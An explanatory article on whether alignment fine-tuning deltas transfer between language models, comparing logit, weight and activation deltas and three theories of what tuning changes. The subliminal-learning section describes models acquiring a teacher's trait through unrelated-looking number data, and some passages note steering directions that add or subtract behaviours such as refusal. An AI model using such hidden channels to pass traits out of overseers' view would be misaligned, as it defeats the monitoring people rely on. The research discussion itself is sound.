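# Does an alignment fine-tuning delta transfer across model families and tokenizers?

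## What a fine-tuning delta is and what it means for one to transfer

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text from a very large collection. In alignment tuning, the developer trains the model further so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and otherwise behaves as people prefer. Any such further training is called fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning delta is the model's numerical parameters after that training minus its parameters before. Anyone who has both sets of parameters can compute the delta and try adding it to another model that never went through the tuning. Researchers have tried this between closely related models, and between models from different developers that differ in internal design and in how they split text. If it works, one round of tuning could serve many models. It would also suggest, though not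 prove, that alignment tuning changes little that is specific to the model it started from.

### How a language model produces text

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) defines a tokenizer as a vocabulary, which is the fixed list of possible tokens, together with a function that maps any text to a sequence of them. Two tokenizers can differ in both. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) give the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer keeps whole and another splits into "dog" and "s". The vocabularies they examined run from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

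The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The lists that come out of each layer are the model's hidden states, or activations. What each layer does to them depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. At the end, an output layer converts the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

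$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a high probability to the token that came next in the training text. The resulting base model continues text whether or not the user wanted a continuation. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on tuning methods, with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy, while a tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

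Supervised tuning produces this change by continuing next-token training on example conversations, which a chat template puts in a standard format with special markers around the user's and the assistant's turns. Preference tuning uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two responses is better. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

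### The delta in logits, weights and activations

The logit delta is the tuned model's scores minus the base model's scores at one position in a text. In an invented example, the earlier question about France can be followed by only two tokens, "What", which would open another question, and "The", which would open an answer. The base model scores them 3 and 1, and its tuned version scores them 0 and 4, so the delta is −3 for "What" and +3 for "The". A different base model scores the two tokens 4 and 3, which gives "The" a probability of 27%. Adding the delta changes those scores to 1 and 6 and raises the probability of "The" to 99%.

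In this example the first model is the donor and the second is the recipient. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that computes this sum for every token generated. It doesn't need any model's weights, only the logits of three models (tuned donor, untuned donor, recipient) over the whole vocabulary. The donor can come from another model family, but it must share the recipient's vocabulary. If entry 5,000 is "The" in one vocabulary and a fragment of a Turkish word in the other, adding the two scores is meaningless. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) describes the same obstacle for any scheme that combines the outputs of several models. Matching the entries that two vocabularies share does not fully solve this, since one model may be scoring "dogs" where the other is scoring "dog".

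The weight delta is the tuned model's weights minus the base model's. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named it a task vector and wrote it as

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor that the experimenter chooses on held-out data. This needs the full weights of donor and recipient, which rules out models that developers offer only as a service. The addition goes number by number, so the two models must have the same architecture. They also need matching coordinates: the number at a given place has to do roughly the same job in both. Models that descend from the same pretrained weights have a good chance of that. Two models that started pretraining from different random numbers can have identical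 shapes and still have no such match, because nothing in training forces a given function into a given place.

For activations, the usual recipe collects pairs of examples that do and do not show some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and averages the difference in hidden states. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes the resulting direction at layer $\ell$ as

$$v_{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell} - h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right)$$

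where $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the hidden states on the two halves of a pair. Adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ to the hidden states while the model runs makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely. The experimenter must be able to read the hidden states and change them mid-run, which in practice means open weights. The obstacle to reuse is partly one of size. Hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, are 4,096 numbers long and the model has 32 layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, from Alibaba, the figures are 3,584 and 28, so a direction from one does not even fit the other. Mistral 7B does match Llama 3.1 8B on both counts, but there is still no reason for the 200th number to mean the same thing in the two models. Raj computed every direction afresh in each model. Moving one across takes some map between the two spaces, such as the learnt projection that *Universal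 Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* uses to compare hidden states of unequal length.

An activation direction of this kind is a looser sort of delta than the other two because it compares two sets of examples inside one model, rather than the model before and after tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses the stricter definition, the tuned model's hidden state minus the base model's on the same text. The difference matters because some behavioural directions are the same in a base model and its instruction-tuned version, according to earlier work that the paper cites. Moving such a direction to a new model transfers something useful, but not necessarily something that tuning added.

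### Measuring transfer

"The delta transfers" becomes a testable claim once it names a test and a share of the available gain. Liu and colleagues call that share the gap closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{S_{\text{with delta}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{tuned directly}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

where each $S$ is the recipient's score on the test. They took the logit delta from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and added it to the 70-billion-parameter version. On AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, the recipient's win rate went from 3.7% to 88.0%, while Meta's own tuned 70B model reaches 90.4%. The gap closed is (88.0 − 3.7) / (90.4 − 3.7), or 97%. On GSM, a set of arithmetic word problems, the same delta took accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, against 51.8% for direct tuning, which is 53%. On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, the figure is above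 100%, because the recipient with the delta beat the directly tuned model. The average that Liu and colleagues report over their five measures is 88%, a poor guide to any one of them.

The ratio also depends on the starting score. Work on training large models with labels from small ones uses a similar ratio, performance gap recovered, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines it as starting from the small model's score rather than the untuned large model's. The small tuned Llama 2 gets 23.0% on GSM, and measured from there, the 70B recipient closes only 31% of the gap to direct tuning. The 53% figure includes all of the recipient's improvement over its untuned score, while the 31% includes only its improvement over the donor. Both ratios are unreliable when there is hardly any gap to close. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization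 with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) marks performance gap recovered as invalid where the small model already outscores the ceiling. Similarly, if direct tuning improves a score by only half a point, noise largely determines the gap closed.

So measuring transfer requires a directly tuned recipient for comparison. Without one, we cannot tell whether a 22-point gain on GSM is nearly all of what tuning offers or a small part of it. Ideally the direct tuning uses the same data and method that produced the delta, but this is often impossible with released models. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) added Llama 2's chat-minus-base weights to versions of Llama 2 that had been further pretrained in Chinese or Korean. They could not run the same RLHF on their recipients without Meta's preference data, and they concede that it remains unclear whether the delta can fully replace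 RLHF.

The numerator needs a control in which the recipient runs under identical conditions without the delta. Experimenters who add a delta may also change other things, such as wrapping the prompt in a chat template, and that alone can improve a base model. A stricter control substitutes a meaningless delta of the same size. Ilharco and colleagues tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting weight delta from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. A random vector of the same magnitude left it at 4.8%. Raj compared activation directions with ones built from examples with shuffled labels, and the real directions did substantially better.

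### Family and tokenizer are separate obstacles

Two models have a shared origin if they descend from the same pretrained weights. Whether they have the same tokenizer is a different matter, and all four combinations exist:

| | Same tokenizer | Different tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared origin** | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B Python, which Meta trained further from it | Llama 3.2 3B and a copy refitted with the Qwen 2 tokenizer |
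| **Separate origin** | Two Pythia models of one size, pretrained from different random seeds | Llama 3 and Qwen 3 |

The refitted Llama comes from *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026), which replaced the model's input and output layers to suit the new token list and then trained it to imitate the original. The Pythia pairs come from *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection with ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, so models in one family can have different origins. Llama 2 7B and 70B are also separate pretraining runs with a common tokenizer, so the 97% on AlpacaFarm belongs in the lower-left cell. Models from different families can also share a tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that Pythia and MPT-7B-8k, which come from different developers, both use the tokenizer of an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B.

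The two obstacles affect each kind of delta differently. A tokenizer mismatch prevents a logit delta from being applied directly, even between models of shared origin. For weight deltas it can be a fairly minor problem. Huang and colleagues moved a chat delta from Mistral 7B to Breeze, a descendant of Mistral with a different vocabulary size, by leaving out the input and output layers, which hold one row of weights per token. Separate origin is the harder problem for weight deltas, because there is then no reason to expect the two models' coordinates to match. Activation directions have much the same problem, and a change of tokenizer also makes it unclear which token positions in one model correspond to which in the other.

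Studies often change the tokenizer and the pretraining run at once. A transfer from Llama 3 to Qwen 3 changes both, along with the architecture, the training data and the length of training. If it fails, any of these could be the cause. Altıntaş and colleagues call it "fraught" to compare the two tokenizers by comparing the two models, so they trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differ only in tokenizer. A transfer experiment between two of those would come close to isolating the effect of the tokenizer, and one between two runs from *PolyPythias* would isolate the effect of the pretraining run.

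### What kind of tuning the delta carries

Lambert divides tuning after pretraining into three kinds. Supervised tuning mainly teaches the question-and-answer format, preference tuning shapes style and hard-to-specify preferences, and reinforcement learning trains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A delta depends on the mix of tuning that produced it, and changing that mix changes the result even when the models and the test stay fixed. When Liu and colleagues replaced the chat-tuned donor with a 7B model tuned on GSM's training problems, the 70B recipient reached 53.9%, against 67.9% for direct tuning on the same problems. This closed 76% of the gap to direct tuning, compared with 53% for the chat delta.

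Format can transfer far more completely than skill. GSM's training answers put the final number after four hash marks, a convention that only the small donor had seen in tuning. More than 99.7% of the recipients' outputs followed it, while about a quarter of the accuracy gap remained at 70B. This also makes the 97% on AlpacaFarm harder to interpret. Untuned models do badly there largely because they struggle to address the question at all, so a delta that did little more than get the recipient to answer the question would probably score well. Llama 2's chat models went through both supervised tuning and RLHF, and a single chat-minus-base delta doesn't separate their contributions to the gain. A cleaner test of preferences would transfer only the difference between a supervised checkpoint and the same model after preference tuning. The Tülu 3 models that Lambert describes come in both versions.

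Deltas from very narrow tuning need the most careful interpretation. *Narrow Finetuning* examined 33 models tuned on a single theme, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice, and averaged the tuned-minus-base hidden states over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When that average was added back during generation, the model produced text resembling the tuning data. The effect looks like overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning data removed most of it. A delta with such a strong, constant signal may be unusually easy to move between models. The paper also warns that narrowly tuned models might not be realistic stand-ins for chat tuning.

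## Three views of what alignment tuning changes in a model

Whether a delta should transfer depends on what tuning does to a model, and researchers disagree about that. In the selection view, tuning picks out behaviour the base model could already produce. In the shared-origin view, a delta makes sense only for the weights it came from. In the translation view, different models store much the same things in different coordinates, so a delta can transfer once someone finds the map between them. These names are labels for convenience, and some researchers hold more than one view.

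### The selection view

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called their version the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains forum arguments, exam papers, advertisements and patient answers to questions, and a base model can continue any of them. Tuning makes it write like the patient answers nearly every time. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the untuned recipient already gave "The" a probability of 27%, so the delta only had to re-rank two plausible tokens.

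If tuning mostly teaches a style, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this by tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, using only supervised tuning. Human judges rated its responses as good as or better than those of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in 43% of cases. The model could also hold a conversation over several turns, although its tuning data contained no examples of one, and adding 30 example conversations greatly improved this ability. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach the skill from nothing. The model was less reliable at handling unsafe requests. With 13 safety-related examples in the tuning data, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent.

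Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, identify two further arguments for the same conclusion. The first is that methods such as LoRA adapt a model by training a small add-on, less than 1% of the model's size. The second is that a well-designed prompt can get a base model to follow instructions without changing its weights. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, not how much ordinary alignment tuning does beyond that. Other critics point to tasks on which performance keeps improving through a lot of further training, which is odd if the model already had the ability. One problem is that the original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and Vergara-Browne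 and colleagues offer a definition based on program length.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a broader version. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some model of those people. Later training elicits and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, tuning selects much more than a format, including personality traits, beliefs and goals. Part of their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a hidden state into a small number of active features. An autoencoder trained on a base model typically still works on the tuned version, which suggests that tuning reuses the base model's concepts. They are unsure how complete the account is.

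The superficial alignment hypothesis does not by itself imply that a delta can transfer between models. The selection view must also assume that other capable base models can already produce the wanted behaviour, because they trained on similar text. The donor then contributes only a preference among outputs, which any recipient that can produce those outputs can use. If so, transfer should depend little on model family and origin, and a lot on the recipient's own ability. A delta should also transfer tone, format and willingness to answer better than facts or skills that the recipient lacks.

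### The shared-origin view

Each change in a weight delta takes effect through the rest of the network. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, use a standard approximation that makes this dependence explicit. For a donor with base weights $\theta_A$ and a delta $\tau$,

$$f(x;\theta_A+\tau)\approx f(x;\theta_A)+\tau^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_A)$$

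Here $f$ is one of the model's outputs, such as the logit of "The". The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists the output's sensitivity to a small increase in each weight. The approximation multiplies each weight's change by the matching sensitivity and adds the products. Suppose a model had just two weights, with sensitivities of 3 and 1, and tuning increased the weights by 2 and 1. The output would rise by 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. In another model, the sensitivities at the same two positions might be −1 and 1, and the same delta would lower the output by 1.

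Training fits the delta to the donor's sensitivities, meaning how much its output shifts when each weight changes. A separately pretrained recipient has its own sensitivities, and nothing has matched them to the donor's. Even two networks that compute the same function can have their internal units in a different order. The delta's effect on the recipient is roughly the sum, over billions of weights, of each weight's change times the recipient's sensitivity to it. Because the changes and sensitivities are unrelated, these products mostly cancel, so the delta should act like random noise, which is harmless if small but damaging if large.

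The linear approximation is rough. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adding the deltas for eight image-recognition tasks at once gave one version of CLIP an average accuracy of 71.4%, against 57.1% when the effect of the deltas was computed with the linear formula alone. But the part of the effect that the formula misses also depends on the starting weights, so accounting for it doesn't help transfer the delta to another model.

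Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, apply the same reasoning to the loss, the error that training reduces. Adding an entry of the delta that has the same sign as the recipient's gradient pushes the recipient's loss up, so they delete such entries. Finding them requires labelled examples and gradients from the recipient, which implies that the delta alone does not carry enough information. They argue that weight deltas often fail to transfer between pretrained models because the models' parameter spaces are misaligned. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) gives the same explanation.

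Ilharco and colleagues combined only models tuned from the same pretrained weights. Many models meet this condition in practice. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the researchers counted over 3,000 that developers had tuned from one copy of BERT-base, an older language model.

The shared-origin view predicts that adding a delta directly works between related models and otherwise does no better than adding a random vector of the same size. It also suggests that the further someone trains a recipient away from the shared weights, the less its sensitivities should resemble the donor's. The argument is much weaker for logits. Models with the same vocabulary score the same tokens, so misaligned weights don't prevent a logit delta from working.

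### The translation view

Two models may have learnt much the same things and merely stored them differently. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. They give three reasons:

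- A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways of representing the world than a model that does few.
- If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to find it.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which leaves less room for each to settle on its own complicated solution.

The hypothesis concerns relations among data points rather than individual coordinates. Huh and colleagues describe a representation $f$ by its inner products,

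$$K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle$$

which stay the same if one rotates all the vectors together. Two models can therefore agree perfectly in this sense even if their individual coordinates don't match. To score agreement, they find each item's nearest neighbours in both models and compute the share that the two lists have in common. Between language models and vision models, the score rises with the language model's ability but reaches only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

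Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) make a narrower claim in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. If two language models share a tokenizer and trained on the same data, there should be an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that approximately converts the hidden states at some layer of one model into those at some layer of the other. The tokenizer must be shared because it affects the data that a model learns from.

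They derive the claim from an assumed universal set of features, which one can picture as properties such as "this text is in French" or "this is about dogs". Each feature has a vector. Let $u(x)$ be the sum of the vectors for the features present in text $x$, weighted by how strongly each is present. A model's hidden states have fewer dimensions than the universal space, so each model holds a compressed version of $u(x)$:

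$$h_S(x)=P_S^{\top}u(x)+b_S,\qquad h_T(x)=P_T^{\top}u(x)+b_T$$

where $S$ is the donor (source), $T$ is the recipient (target), the $P$ matrices do the compressing and the $b$ terms are constants. Solving the first equation for $u(x)$ and substituting the result into the second gives

$$h_T(x)\approx A\,h_S(x)+p,\qquad A=P_T^{\top}\left(P_S^{\top}\right)^{\dagger},\qquad p=b_T-A\,b_S$$

The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix. The matrix $A$ maps the donor's hidden state up into the universal space and then down into the recipient's space. For this to work, both models must activate the same features with the same strength at the chosen layers. The pseudoinverse cannot recover information lost in the donor's compression, so the map is exact only if the recipient's hidden states don't depend on that information.

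An activation direction is a difference between hidden states, so the constant cancels and, in theory, $A$ alone should be enough to map the direction from one model to another. Bello and colleagues used learnt maps to transfer steering directions from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one.

On a strict reading, their hypothesis does not cover transfer from Llama to Qwen. They list transfer between families as an open question and name tokenization as a major obstacle. The Platonic hypothesis does extend across families, but it doesn't supply a map between them. Expecting a linear map to carry an alignment delta between families therefore combines the two hypotheses. It also assumes that a map learnt on ordinary text stays accurate for the shift that tuning introduces. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026)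 compares behavioural directions across five families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, without requiring a shared tokenizer or training data. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained networks of one architecture often end up in the same region of weight space once their units are reordered. If so, even a weight delta might transfer between such networks after a suitable reordering.

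Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, ask whether the convergence extends to what tuning changes. They measured how tuning on a task shifts the similarity between each image and each text prompt in models that compare the two. Every such model has these similarities, so the shifts can be compared even between models with hidden states of different sizes. When different models learnt the same task, their shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Shifts from different tasks in one model averaged 0.23. The models' shifts seem to have a common component, but the model-specific remainder is about as large. The tuning taught image classification, so this is at best an analogy for alignment tuning.

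Researchers disagree about how far models converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for what chance alone would produce. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), neighbour overlap still grew with model size after the correction, but the growth in measures that compare whole spaces largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the disappearance can come from applying the correction to the highest score over many layers, and they regard global convergence as an open question. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on one global measure and trained models only 0.612, so some of the measured similarity probably comes from the common architecture. The dispute matters for transfer because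 a single linear map has to fit the whole space, and agreement about neighbours doesn't guarantee that such a map exists. Moving a direction and checking whether the recipient's behaviour changes is more informative than measuring similarity.

### Where the views conflict

The selection view and the translation view can both be true because they answer different questions. The selection view is that tuning brings out something pretraining put in the model, while the translation view concerns how two models encode it. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine the two views in *The Master Key Hypothesis*. They propose that a capability is a direction in a small subspace of the hidden states, that a linear map can carry this direction to another model, and that adding it there amplifies an ability the recipient already has in latent form. If the recipient lacks the ability, they expect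 transfer to fail. Their main experiments transfer step-by-step and mathematical reasoning between model sizes within a family and do not test preference tuning. The shared-origin view is compatible with both other views if it covers only adding raw weights, but it conflicts with them if it is extended to every kind of transfer.

Recent work on subliminal learning bears on that extension. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait by training on outputs that seem unrelated to it, such as number sequences from a model tuned to prefer a particular animal. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, showed that under suitable conditions this training moves a student in the teacher's direction if both started from the same weights. They found no transfer between independently initialized models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that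 the student can recover the trait from the number patterns only if it shares the teacher's internal structures connecting the two, and that networks with different initial weights may never develop the same structures. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise describes the effect as occurring primarily between models with a shared initialization.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless found subliminal learning between models that differed in initial weights, data order, training corpus, size or architecture, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs beat every control run, and among those the median gain in the probability of the chosen animal was 35 percentage points. When initial weights and data order both differed, the figures were 19% and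 0.8 points. In the OLMo models, from another developer, the median gain was 3.4 points when teacher and student shared a corpus but not initial weights, and 2.1 points when they shared initial weights but not a corpus. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require a shared origin, which may not always be the part of a model's history that matters most. But these students learn by adjusting their own weights, which in effect translates the preference into a form that fits them, so the result doesn't show that a weight delta would work if added directly to an unrelated model.

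Researchers also disagree about whether the recipient already had the behaviour, as the selection view requires. A successful transfer doesn't settle this, because some kinds of delta can add much more than others. A logit delta is recomputed from the donor at every token, so it could in principle supply facts that the recipient never learnt. A single activation direction stays fixed throughout, which leaves far less room for new knowledge. If adding such a direction makes a base model solve harder problems, the ability was probably already there. Testing whether a prompt alone produces the behaviour in the untuned recipient also helps.

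The last disagreement is over whether tuning that transfers must be superficial. If the selection view is right, superficial tuning should transfer, but a successful transfer wouldn't prove that the tuning was superficial. If two models represent mathematics in the same way up to a linear map, a change to a deep mathematical ability could transfer too. A failed transfer wouldn't prove that the tuning was deep, either. A weight delta that only taught the donor to open with a greeting would still fail in an unrelated model, because the coordinates wouldn't match.

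The logit rows in the table below assume that the donor and recipient share a vocabulary. All three views predict that transfer will succeed between models with a shared origin, so only experiments on models of separate origin can distinguish the views. Liu and colleagues' AlpacaFarm result used two separately pretrained Llama 2 models and is already evidence against extending the shared-origin view to logits.

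| Delta | Origin | Selection view | Shared-origin view | Translation view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logits** | Shared | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers |
| **Logits** | Separate | Transfers if the recipient is capable enough | No firm prediction; fails if the view extends to outputs | Transfers, since the tokens are already common coordinates |
| **Weights** | Shared | Transfers | Transfers, less well as the recipient moves away from the shared weights | Transfers |
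| **Weights** | Separate | No prediction | Fails | Fails if added directly; may work after reordering units, given the same architecture |
| **Activations** | Shared | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers with little or no mapping |
| **Activations** | Separate | The recipient should have a matching direction, but the view gives no way to find it | Fails if added directly; fails even with a map if the view extends to all transfer | Transfers through a linear map |

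## Adding a small model's logit shift to another model with the same tokenizer

A logit delta, or logit shift, can be applied between models that share a vocabulary without mapping one vocabulary to the other. The mathematics of preference tuning also gives a theoretical reason to expect the shift to work on models other than its donor.

### The implicit reward

In RLHF, the developer rewards good responses but penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, training maximises

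$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's probability for each whole response and $r$ is the reward. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how much drifting costs. The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form:

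$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta=1$, a response whose reward is 2 points higher than another's becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times more likely relative to it than before. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

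The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which response scores higher. The log-ratio of the tuned model to its base is therefore an implicit reward, which one can compute from the two models without knowing the reward used to train them. If that implicit reward captures a general judgement about text, such as a preference for polite answers over rude ones, it should be just as usable with a different base model.

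The derivation does not show that the shift will be useful on another model, which has to be tested by experiment. For any two models, if the reward is defined as their log-ratio, the second model is automatically the optimum for that reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use this to extend the argument to supervised tuning. But a reward defined this way also includes the donor's mistakes and any other accidental changes. It matches the reward the developer intended only if training reached the optimum, which *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) explicitly does not assume of real, finite training. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, point out that the scale is also unknown, because the shift is the reward divided by $\beta$ and the two models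 alone don't determine either value.

### Emulated fine-tuning and the cost of going token by token

Mitchell and colleagues call their method emulated fine-tuning. It multiplies a large base model's probabilities by a small model's tuned-to-base ratio:

$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{large}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}$$

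This formula concerns whole responses, and sampling from it exactly would require a sum over every response the model could write. Mitchell and colleagues instead apply it to one token at a time and make the probabilities add up to 1 at each step. That leaves out a factor. In the exact version, each candidate token also gets a weight for what is likely to follow it:

$$V(y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\sum_{s>t}\delta_s\right)\right]$$

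where $\delta_s$ is the small model's log-ratio at a later token $s$, and the average runs over the ways the large base model might continue.

Suppose the large model is equally likely to open with "Sure" or "Well", and the shift for both is zero. After "Sure" it always writes something that the donor's tuning made less likely, with a total shift of −2, and after "Well" the later shifts are zero. If the shift is added token by token, the large model still opens with "Sure" half the time. The exact formula multiplies the weight of "Sure" by $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, which reduces its probability to 12%. The token-by-token method penalizes the bad text only when the model reaches it, and by then there may be no good continuation.

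$V$ always equals 1 when the recipient is the donor's own base model, so the error appears only when the recipient is a different model, as in transfer. Other work has the same problem. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) argues that the value of a partial response should be its expected return over possible continuations, and *TGDPO* (2025) proves that adding up the best token-level results gives only an upper bound on the best result for a whole response. Adding up the shift over several tokens before acting on it is a partial remedy, which *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) used when a pair of small GPT-2 models served as the reward for training two larger ones.

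Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, using 256 prompts from each of two datasets and GPT-4 as the judge. Combining small-scale tuning with a large base model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. The reverse combination, large-scale tuning with a small base, mostly improved helpfulness. This fits the selection view, in which facts come from pretraining. However, the Llama 2 chat models were the only donors trained with RLHF, and the rest had only supervised tuning. The accuracy figures are also rough, because GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether a response contained a factual error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves, they mostly sided with GPT-4.

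### Proxy-tuning on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues arrived at the same calculation independently and called it proxy-tuning. They write it with logits:

$$\tilde{s}=s_{\text{recipient}}+\alpha\left(s_{\text{expert}}-s_{\text{anti-expert}}\right)$$

The expert is the small tuned model, the anti-expert is its untuned version, and $\alpha$, which is 1 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the shift. Logits differ from log-probabilities by a constant shared by all tokens, which softmax removes, so this is the same method as emulated fine-tuning.

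Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the recipient is choosing among three first tokens:

| | Sure | Sorry | The |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipient's logit** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Probability before** | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| **Shift from the small pair** | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| **New logit** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Probability after** | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

"Sorry" goes from unlikely to the most likely token. "The" becomes slightly less likely even though its own shift is zero, because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. The outcome also depends on the recipient's original logit for "Sure". If that logit had been 6, the same shift would have left "Sure" at 94%.

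The Llama 2 results are dated but remain the standard demonstration. Using the 7B chat model as the expert, Liu and colleagues closed an average of 91% of the gap to direct tuning at 13B and 88% at 70B. The table gives the percentage for each test, calculated from their scores, and includes their experiments with donors tuned for code and for trivia questions.

| Test | Donor's tuning | 13B recipient | 70B recipient |
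|---|---|---|---|
| **AlpacaFarm** (open-ended instructions) | Chat | 95% | 97% |
| **ToxiGen** (avoiding toxic continuations) | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| **TruthfulQA**, open-ended | Chat | 105% | 121% |
| **TruthfulQA**, multiple choice | Chat | 82% | 65% |
| **GSM** (arithmetic word problems) | Chat | 77% | 53% |
| **CodexEval** (writing Python functions) | Code | 71% | 32% |
| **DS-1000** (Python problems from Stack Overflow) | Code | 54% | 28% |
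| **TriviaQA** (trivia questions) | TriviaQA | 84% | 98% |

On the tests of manner, the shift works about as well at 70B as at 13B. On arithmetic and code, it closes much less of the gap at 70B, probably because direct tuning lets a large model use abilities that a 7B donor lacks, and the donor's shift can't steer it towards them. The pattern reverses on TriviaQA, which would make sense if the shift mainly makes the recipient give short answers. The 70B recipient reached 62.7%, well above the donor's 55.8%, presumably because it had learned more trivia.

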